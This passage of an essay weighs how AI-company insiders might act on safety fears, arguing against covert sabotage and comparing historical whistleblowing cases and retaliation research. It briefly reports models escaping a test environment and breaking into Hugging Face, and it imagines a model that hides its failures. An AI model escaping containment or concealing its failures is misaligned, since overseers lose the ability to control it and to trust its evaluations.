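Sabotage is harder to dismiss on philosophical grounds, because Delmas has also defended some covert and disruptive lawbreaking. *A Duty to Resist* (2018) argues that resistance to serious injustice does not always have to be open or polite. If a training run really threatened many lives, an insider might think that damaging a company's computers was a small wrong by comparison.

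Secret sabotage, though, gives nobody a reason to change their mind, whereas a leak at least puts a claim in front of people who can test it. The company sees a technical fault, repairs it and carries on, while the public hears nothing about the danger. The saboteur has to hide the motive while the plan continues, so colleagues can't point out mistakes in the saboteur's reasoning. If the company discovers the sabotage, it will investigate its staff, and people who share the saboteur's concerns may lose their access and credibility.

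Sabotage may also damage the systems that keep a model under control. An employee seldom understands everything that depends on the part they can change. A fault meant to delay training could instead weaken monitoring or containment, or corrupt the evidence that testers use to decide whether a model is safe. This is not a minor risk, because models have already escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The developer could end up with a more dangerous model and know less about what is wrong with it.

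An insider who damaged a system and immediately explained why could not be accused of secrecy, but would still endanger safeguards. A real insider would hardly ever know all the facts that philosophers can stipulate to justify sabotage: that a catastrophe is certain, that no one else can act in time, and that the damage will prevent it without hurting anyone. Someone with enough access to interfere with a training run can usually also refuse to work on it, warn the people who can stop it, or stop it openly if that is part of their job.

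## What happened to insiders in other industries

Insiders at AI companies have few precedents in their own field, but engineers, scientists and laboratory workers in other fields have been deciding for decades whether to warn someone, and whom. In several cases, investigators later questioned the people involved and published their memos, so readers can trace a warning from the person who gave it to the people who could have acted on it.

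### Szilard and Rotblat at the Manhattan Project

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb programme because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the likely target was Japan. Szilard wrote a petition to President Truman. The 3 July version, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in that phase of the war. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), accepted their use if Japan refused surrender terms that had been made public in detail. Sixty-nine colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed the final version with him.

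The work was secret, so Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which included General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves had already asked a British adviser how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, and the FBI was following Szilard. Groves held the petition until 1 August, then sent it to the war secretary's office. Truman apparently never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The petition might have failed anyway, since senior officials had already heard and rejected similar arguments. Szilard had more success after the war, when scientists could lobby openly and helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control.

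Joseph Rotblat had left the project months earlier. He had joined because he thought an Allied bomb might deter Hitler from using a German one, and he resigned in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that security officials had a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and that his belongings disappeared on the train home. The officials also forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his reasons could not persuade anyone else. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for his later work against nuclear weapons.

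### The night before the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments, and after a cold launch in January 1985 he found soot where hot gas had blown past one. That July, Boisjoly (1985) wrote a memo warning Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that an O-ring failure could be disastrous. Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but Boisjoly thought the company was still giving the problem too little attention.

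On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by this advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony about the call.

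Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers reversed the recommendation. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody answered.

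The engineers' evidence had weaknesses. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and gas had also leaked past a seal during a launch at 75°F. But the managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

The officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed that he had chosen not to take it to the next level of management. Mulloy thought the matter was settled, partly because NASA's launch rules set no temperature limit for the joints. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the advice. That is easier to say after a disaster, but calling him that night would have taken little effort. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven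 people on board.

Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and contradicted his managers' testimony. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he recalls that Thiokol then cut him off from NASA and from the main work on the joint's redesign, while telling him how important he was to that work. An executive scolded him for making the company's problems public. Angry senators got him his old duties back, but he found the change superficial and went on sick leave that July. He later received disability pay of 60% of his salary. NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. His memos had far more effect once he could give them to investigators independent of Thiokol and the shuttle managers.

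### Ed Pierson and the 737 MAX factory

In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), Pierson told Congress what he had seen as a senior manager at the Boeing factory in Renton, Washington, that built the 737 MAX. In 2018, late parts had left more than ten times the normal number of jobs behind schedule. Planned overtime had more than doubled, and recorded quality problems had risen by over 30%. Boeing still wanted to build aircraft faster. Pierson skipped several levels of management and asked the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line.

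| Date | Whom he told | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2018 | Head of the 737 programme, by email | Replied that safety came before schedule, but didn't address stopping the line |
| 18 July 2018 | The same executive, in person | Refused to stop the line and promised a quality review |
| 19 December 2018, after the first crash | Chief executive | Asked the general counsel to follow up, who telephoned in January |
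| January and February 2019 | Company lawyers | Found nothing in Boeing's data to suggest hidden safety problems |
| 19 February 2019 | Board of directors | Had not replied when the second crash happened on 10 March |
| March to August 2019 | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents | Interviewed him by telephone in June, then said his concerns fell outside its investigations |
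| September to November 2019 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers | Treated his first letter as a report to its safety hotline |

When Pierson told the programme head that the military had stopped work over less serious problems, the programme head answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson recorded the conversation in an email the next day. He had retired voluntarily before the first crash and reported no retaliation to Congress, but he spent more than ten months writing letters, some through lawyers.

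The fact that two planes crashed does not show that Pierson had identified the cause. In Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*, Boeing called any link between the factory's condition and the accidents "completely unfounded". The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, mainly blamed design flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and failures by management and the FAA. Pierson argued that investigators also needed to explain why sensors on nearly new aircraft had failed. The first plane to crash was using a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, but the sensor it replaced had also failed within months.

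His choice of recipient also mattered. The NTSB was looking for the causes of particular accidents, while he was describing conditions affecting hundreds of aircraft. The FAA had authority over production, but he did not approach it until both aircraft had crashed. In 2019 he recommended requiring Boeing to get the FAA's approval before raising its production rate. In 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing after work at Renton, and the FAA then capped the rate.

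### The Theranos laboratory inspection

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two recent graduates who worked there, saw its machines fail quality checks and colleagues discard inconvenient results. In 2014 Shultz wrote to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and received a contemptuous reply from the company's president. Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board but believed Holmes. Cheung also complained to managers, and she and Shultz resigned that spring.

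Shultz and Cheung later spoke to a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Lawyers for Theranos threatened both of them, and Shultz's family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories, and CMS inspectors visited the Theranos laboratory that autumn. CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so a routine renewal was also due, but the inspectors used the complaint to decide where to look.

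In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that it had found serious deficiencies in five areas. Those in one area, the testing of blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) explains that this is a formal category for violations that have caused, or are likely to cause, serious injury or death. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had deficiencies in that area. CMS found the company's correction plan inadequate, and Theranos faced a fine of $10,000 a day, according to G2 Intelligence's *Theranos Faces New Challenges and Increasing Federal Scrutiny*. That July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, after Cheung testified.

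CMS inspectors could enter the laboratory, read the test records and compare them with written rules, so the agency did not have to decide whether Cheung was more believable than a famous founder. It issued its findings about four months after her letter. But she sent that letter about seventeen months after she resigned, and patients received unreliable results in the meantime.

### Frances Haugen's documents

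Frances Haugen worked on misinformation and counter-espionage at Facebook, and came to believe that it repeatedly put profit ahead of users' safety. She left in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, according to *Whistleblower to Senate*. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) describes her complaints to the SEC, her leak to The Wall Street Journal and her Senate testimony that October. No law made Facebook's products illegal merely because they harmed teenagers. Her lawyers therefore alleged in the complaints that the company had misled its investors, as Whistleblower Network News' *Transparency, Profits, Safety, and Democracy* explains.

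A Facebook spokesman pointed out that Haugen had not worked on child safety and had no direct knowledge of it. This objection was weaker because she had brought the company's own research, not just her opinion. The argument was therefore mostly about what that research meant, and Facebook said that news coverage had mischaracterised it.

Haugen feared that Facebook would use its resources to destroy her, but it is not known to have sued her. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram soon after the first articles appeared, and dozens of states sued its parent company in 2023 over harm to young users. The SEC is not known to have acted on her complaints. European legislators were already negotiating a law that would require large platforms to undergo audits and give researchers access to data when she testified to the European Parliament.

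*Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) compares Facebook's regulators to a transport department that could only watch cars drive down the highway. The regulators could see some of the damage but couldn't examine the cause. The documents Haugen disclosed let outsiders see inside the company once, but gave no American agency the power to keep looking or to order a change.

### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

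Most of these insiders had to work out for themselves how to reach someone who could act on their concerns. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has a formal process for staff who disagree with its technical decisions. It set this up around 1976, apparently because some staff had been raising their concerns in public.

NRC (2014) describes how staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can raise disagreements. They usually begin with an informal conversation, and an open-door policy lets them ask to meet any manager, including the chairman. Employees asked to review a draft can file a "non-concurrence" before the agency makes its decision. Anyone who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel then examines the technical question, a senior manager decides it, and the employee can appeal.

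The agency's own records show that many staff distrust this system. In 2000 the NRC's inspector general found that some cases had taken years and that staff strongly believed filing one would harm their careers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, only 64% of staff in a 2015 survey believed that people could tell their superiors the truth without fear of reprisal. One in five had heard of a colleague who had faced a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. The same advocacy group says elsewhere that only 15% would be willing to use the differing-opinion process.

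Utility Dive reports that in a 2016 survey of people who had filed an opinion, every respondent felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, although a critic of the agency, cautioned that there might have been only one respondent. The inspector general's finding and the broader survey are better evidence, though they measure fear of punishment more than punishment itself.

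The NRC has at least asked these questions and published many of the answers, which no major AI developer is known to have done. A formal dissent also leaves a record that outsiders can request later, even if the dissenter lost the argument inside the agency. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) sent the agency a letter requesting non-concurrences while inquiring into its sweeping rewrite of nuclear safety rules.

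### NASA's formal dissent after Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing seven astronauts. In a case study for its staff, NASA (2013) blames unanswered emails, heated arguments with no follow-up, and confusion over who was responsible for handling the problem. It suggests that a formal request to the mission's engineering managers might have forced an official answer.

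NASA then created a process that it now calls Formal Dissent. NASA (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone believes is against the agency's interests and important enough for higher managers to review promptly. The dissent can go up to the agency's head. Technical authorities, who are specialists covering engineering, safety and health, are responsible for guiding it upwards. They report separately from the project's managers, so an engineer's dissent does not depend on the person whose schedule is at risk.

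In 2006 the process worked as NASA intended. Its safety chief and chief engineer both opposed a shuttle launch because foam might again break off the tank. Michael Griffin, who headed the agency and was accountable for the risk, heard their case before deciding to fly. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that the chief engineer felt everyone had been free to speak. The shuttle returned safely, but that doesn't prove the two men wrong, since a risky flight will usually succeed.

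The 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule went much worse. Thruster failures left NASA's managers arguing over whether two astronauts could safely come home in it. The astronauts returned in another company's spacecraft, so the cautious side eventually won. But people interviewed for NASA's investigation described yelling in meetings and a climate in which managers ignored dissenting views, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. One called it "probably the ugliest environment that I’ve been in". NASA had already had a formal process for dissent for many years. Such a process can get a dissent to the right people, but senior people still determine the consequences of filing one.

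### Why some warnings worked

The Theranos complaint led most directly to the result its author wanted. The table compares the conditions that each insider faced.

| Warning | Authority able to inspect or stop the activity | Clear standard | Evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's petition | The president, but Groves controlled access to him | None | A moral argument from 70 scientists | Three weeks before Hiroshima |
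| Challenger | Senior launch officials, whom nobody told | No temperature limit for the joints | Photographs and limited test data | The night before launch |
| 737 MAX factory | The FAA, which Pierson told after both crashes | Quality figures, but no set point for stopping the line | Emails and factory figures | Over four months before the first crash |
| Theranos | CMS | Federal laboratory rules | What two employees had seen, then the company's own records | After patients had received results |
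| Facebook | No American regulator of product safety | Mainly the rules against misleading investors | Thousands of pages of company research | After the products were in wide use |

Haugen had by far the most documents and Cheung probably had the fewest, so the number of documents doesn't explain the difference. Cheung needed only enough evidence to make an inspection worthwhile, because CMS could collect the rest. An insider who reports to a newspaper or a legislature has to supply much more of the proof.

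A clear standard also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from it. If NASA's launch rules had contained the 53°F limit, Mulloy would have needed a waiver, and Boisjoly would not have had to show that the seal would fail. But a standard is weak if managers can set it aside quietly. After earlier damage to the seals, NASA had placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row without the most senior officials knowing.

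An early warning isn't enough either. Boisjoly wrote his memo six months before the disaster, and Pierson sent his first email well before the first crash. Both wrote to managers under pressure to keep to a schedule. The outside bodies that could have examined the problem became involved only after people had died.

These five cases are famous because of how they ended. Boisjoly's advice would have been just as sound if Challenger had landed safely, but few people outside the company would know his name. When a manager listens and fixes a fault, there is no disaster to investigate. People also forget the insider who stopped a project over a danger that turned out not to exist. We can therefore learn from these cases how a warning gets lost, but not how often that happens or how often insiders are right. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were.

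### How AI differs

CMS inspectors judged Theranos against detailed rules that the company had not written. A medical laboratory can also check its accuracy by testing a sample whose correct result is already known. AI developers largely write their own safety frameworks, so an inspector might confirm that a developer had run a test but not know whether passing it was good evidence of safety.

American regulators can shut down a reactor, ground an aircraft or revoke a laboratory's certificate. No American agency has a comparably clear power to stop the release of an AI model, though the European Commission can restrict one in its own market. An AI company can also do harm faster than these precedents suggest. A model can cause damage while the company is using it only internally, and nobody can recall a model's weights once the company has published them.

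Investigators can often repeat a test on an AI model, whereas NASA could not launch Challenger again to see whether the seal would hold. An evaluator can run the same version of a model thousands of times if the developer has kept it and allows access. An insider can therefore help a great deal just by recording exactly which version behaved badly and under what conditions.

The engineer who finds that a promised biological weapons test has no result is closest to Cheung's position. The commitment is in writing, the law requires a large developer in California to keep it, and an official can demand the records. The employee whose model hides its failures is closer to Boisjoly, because the employee's observations are worrying but violate no agreed limit. That employee needs a technical reviewer who is independent of the release schedule and a guarantee that an unresolved objection will reach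 the person who approves the release, both of which NASA's process offers on paper.

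## What studies find about results and retaliation

Researchers have used court files, hotline records and surveys to measure what whistleblowing achieves and how often employers punish it. Nearly all of this work is about wrongdoing at American companies, mostly fraud, which leaves accounts and settlements that researchers can measure.

### How much fraud employees expose

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied who first exposed large frauds. They began with shareholder lawsuits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They removed suits that looked frivolous, including those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who had prompted the exposure.

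The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of these 216 frauds. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 12% of all 216.

Dyck and colleagues credited each case only to whoever exposed it first. They assigned Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, although the press usually calls Enron employee Sherron Watkins the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the case may count as the reporter's, so the 17% figure for employees could be too low. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the frauds are, strictly speaking, alleged.

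Employees' tips exposed roughly a fifth of the fraud cases in surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which is close to the result of Dyck and colleagues. The association, a professional body, regularly asks its members about the largest case they have recently investigated. Tips led to the discovery of 40% of the cases in the 2018 edition of its *Report to the Nations* and 43% in the 2024 edition, but only about half of the tips came from employees, and the rest came from customers, suppliers and others. The often-quoted claim that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud appears to come from these surveys and to count all tips, not just those from employees.

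The association's survey is also about a different kind of wrongdoing, "occupational fraud", in which people abuse their jobs to enrich themselves, usually by stealing from their employer. The employer is the victim, so it normally wants to know. An engineer who reports that executives skipped a safety test can't expect the company to be as receptive.

### Whether reports change what companies do

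The largest study of internal reporting, by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. As AIWI's *AI Companies* notes, they found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), their summary of an earlier version with just over 900 companies, gives the size of the effect. When staff use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one, the company had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. Companies with more internal reports did not have more reports made to regulators.

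Managers who treat a rise in complaints as bad news are therefore probably misreading it. But the study does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable. Among the larger companies, those with weak governance used them less. Good management may therefore explain both the reports and the lower legal costs. The professors also never saw the text of the reports and could not check whether anyone had fixed the problems. According to Fulcrum Inquiry (2019), a consultancy that summarised a draft, 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 16% concerned business integrity. The results are weak evidence on whether a hotline would reveal a missing biological weapons test.

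Soltes, in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of 250 companies and found obstacles at a fifth of them, such as disconnected phone lines and web links to the wrong page. Even a working hotline may not help if misconduct is punished weakly. In the laboratory experiment in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), punishment was mild and hesitant. Almost nobody reported misconduct, and it was more common with a reporting system than without one. Participants in an experiment have no career to lose, so the result is at most a warning about reporting systems that lack effective sanctions.

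Complaints to outside authorities also seem to change companies' conduct. Jaron Wilde (2017) compared companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the US Department of Labor to similar companies without complaints. Companies that faced complaints became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. Some might have improved anyway after an unusually bad year. Wilde also had to infer misconduct partly from statistical signs in the accounts, since few companies admit to it.

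Insiders can be useful even when the authorities already know about a problem. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes research by Andrew Call and colleagues on enforcement actions over false financial statements. Penalties were higher and executives' prison sentences longer when a whistleblower took part, and whistleblowers often helped after the regulator had opened its investigation. The punishments may have been harsher partly because the worst cases attract more whistleblowers.

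### What happens to the people who report

The bleakest well-known figure on retaliation comes from Dyck and colleagues. Of the 17 employees named in the press, 14 (82%) said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. With so few people, the true rate in similar scandals could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 96%.

In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. They found court documents for 1,666 complaints by employees. In 897 of these, the employee had clearly raised the matter inside the company first. By these employees' accounts, their companies ignored 61% of the reports, tried to cover up 10% and opened investigations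 into only 6%.

Of the 897, 505 (56%) said the company had fired them, and 275 (31%) described no retaliation. The paper reports 37% for dismissals because it divides by all 1,355 answers, and some people listed several kinds of retaliation. These figures come from people who were suing the company, and employees whose managers had listened and fixed the problem had little reason to sue.

The long-term results are less grim. Dey and colleagues found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these whistleblowers had taken about a year to find new work. The next job was as good or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. Compared with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company, 86 of the whistleblowers later lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7 to 9% lower, which suggests a loss of up to about $6,500 a year.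 They were no more likely to divorce or get into trouble with the law.

Neighbourhood income is a rough measure of someone's pay, and people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile. Public records also cannot show whether someone is depressed or anxious. Still, the two studies are compatible, because employees who expose a serious fraud have a high chance of losing their jobs, but most seem to find comparable ones eventually.

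Surveys of ordinary workers should give a better idea of the risk of raising a routine concern, but their results vary widely. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 survey of American workers, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. In a 2020 survey by the Center's successor organization, the figure was 79%. Changes in how the surveys reached people or defined retaliation may explain much of the rise, since retaliation itself is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years.

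*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, 2005) combined results from 26 samples with almost 19,000 people. It found that retaliation depended more on the reporter's circumstances at work than on what kind of person they were. An insider can therefore learn more from how the company treated the last few people who complained than from an average across industries. Personal and workplace characteristics were much better at predicting whether people said they would report wrongdoing than whether they actually did, so surveys about hypothetical wrongdoing are a poor guide to behaviour.

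### Two traps in retaliation statistics

Suppose 1,000 employees raise a concern with a manager. The company handles 940 of these quietly and punishes 5% of the employees involved, or 47 people. The other 60 become public disputes, and the company punishes 80% of the employees involved, or 48 people. A study of only the public disputes would find a retaliation rate of 80%, but the rate among all 1,000 employees is 9.5%.

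Which figure is more relevant depends on the concern. Someone asking a colleague about a missing form faces roughly the lower risk. Someone accusing the chief executive of lying about a safety test has much more reason to expect a public dispute, and should take the higher figure seriously. Dyck and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction, because people who expected the worst probably stayed silent. The consequences that researchers observe may therefore be milder than those the silent employees would have faced.

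Citing research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and others, AIWI claims that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure alone doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to the government, because that also depends on what share of whistleblowers report internally.

If 90% of all whistleblowers report inside the company first, and all whistleblowers face the same risk of retaliation, then 90% of retaliation cases will involve internal reporters. Dividing the odds that a retaliation case involves an internal reporter (90 to 10, or 9) by the odds that any whistleblower is one gives the risk for internal reporters relative to others. The table shows this ratio for several assumed shares of internal reporters among all whistleblowers.

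| Share of whistleblowers who report internally first | Risk for internal reporters compared with those who go straight outside |
|---|---|
| 54% | 7.7 times as high |
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half as high |

The 54% comes from the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, and the 75% from people who won SEC awards in 2021. Both groups include only people who eventually went to the government and leave out everyone who told a manager and stopped there, so the share of all whistleblowers who report internally must be higher. The 90% claim could therefore be true whether internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting, equally dangerous or safer. The legal reasons for caution about internal reports, such as the limits of the Dodd-Frank Act, do not depend on that claim.

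A separate figure of over 90% comes from reviews, cited by Dey and colleagues, of complaints to two American advocacy groups. It is the share of complainants who described reprisals or threats. People usually contact such groups because something has gone wrong, so a high rate is to be expected.

### Do rewards and legal protection bring more people forward?

Dey and colleagues tested the effect of money by comparing 5,138 lawsuits across the country before and after three federal appeals courts made decisions between 1994 and 2007. The decisions raised the likely rewards for whistleblowers in those courts' regions but not elsewhere. Where rewards rose, people filed about 7% more lawsuits, though the evidence for this increase is statistically weak. The government investigated lawsuits there for over a third longer, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by three percentage points.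 That share should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted baseless claims. Employees also did not become less likely to tell the company first.

An earlier comparison also suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare (only seven of 17 cases), where rewards are available because the government is a major customer, compared with 14% in other industries. They found no sign that legal protection alone had a similar effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave staff new protection from retaliation, employees' share of exposed frauds fell from 18% to 13%, though only five cases came after the law. An employee may reasonably doubt that protection for their current job will help much if the rest of the industry refuses to hire them.

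Very large rewards might still do harm. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model in which a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it for money. If the reward is too high, the manager keeps quiet and nobody fixes the defect. The model has no data behind it, but AI companies already have other reasons to restrict who sees safety results.

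Dey and colleagues put the average expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for two decades. But most lawsuits pay nothing, and successful whistleblowers wait four years on average. For an AI researcher earning the median pay reported for Anthropic's engineers, an 8.6% loss would be about $48,000 a year, and $140,000 would cover less than three years of it.

The SEC's whistleblower programme pays large awards to few people. In the 2024 fiscal year it received 24,980 tips, over 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. Awards usually reward tips made years earlier, so these figures don't give a success rate, but an insider still should not count on an award.

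### From fraud to disputed forecasts of danger

These findings apply best to AI concerns that resemble fraud. If a developer lies about an evaluation or skips a test it promised to run, records can show whether the whistleblower was right, as they can in accounting fraud. A company that sold a model to a federal agency after falsely claiming to have tested it might face a False Claims Act suit, and the whistleblower could receive a share of any settlement. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and if a catastrophe never happens, there is no settlement for them to share.

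The findings about accuracy hardly apply to an employee who thinks a model could cause a disaster because it hides its failures. In the fraud studies, a settlement is a rough sign that the complaint had merit. Suppose this employee correctly estimates a 10% chance of serious harm, and the company releases the model anyway. Nine times out of ten, nothing happens and the warning looks mistaken. If the company delays the release and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented anything, so no study of past whistleblowers can show how often such forecasts are right.

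Retaliation depends more on how a company treats dissent than on the subject of the report, so those results probably apply better to AI companies. But skilled AI researchers can often find another employer quickly, as Jan Leike did, while those who hold a lot of unsold shares may have more to lose than the workers in these studies.

Almost no usable numbers exist for the AI industry itself. Five people whose dismissals from OpenAI became public between 2024 and 2026 had raised safety or security concerns or opposed a product: Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. OpenAI denies that it dismissed any of them for those reasons. A retaliation rate calculated from these cases could be 0% or 100%, depending on whose account one believes, and it would leave out everyone whose concern never became public.

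AIWI's interviews and its survey of staff could reach people who have never made the news. But every question is optional, including which company the person works for, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer. Answers about what holds staff back will also reflect what they fear, which may differ from what happens to those who report.

Only the companies can supply most of the missing figures. AIWI wants them to publish how many reports they receive, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of people leave after reporting a concern. It says no major AI company does so, although 54% of the companies in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. The share who leave would be most informative alongside the departure rate of similar colleagues who reported nothing, since many people in this industry change jobs anyway.
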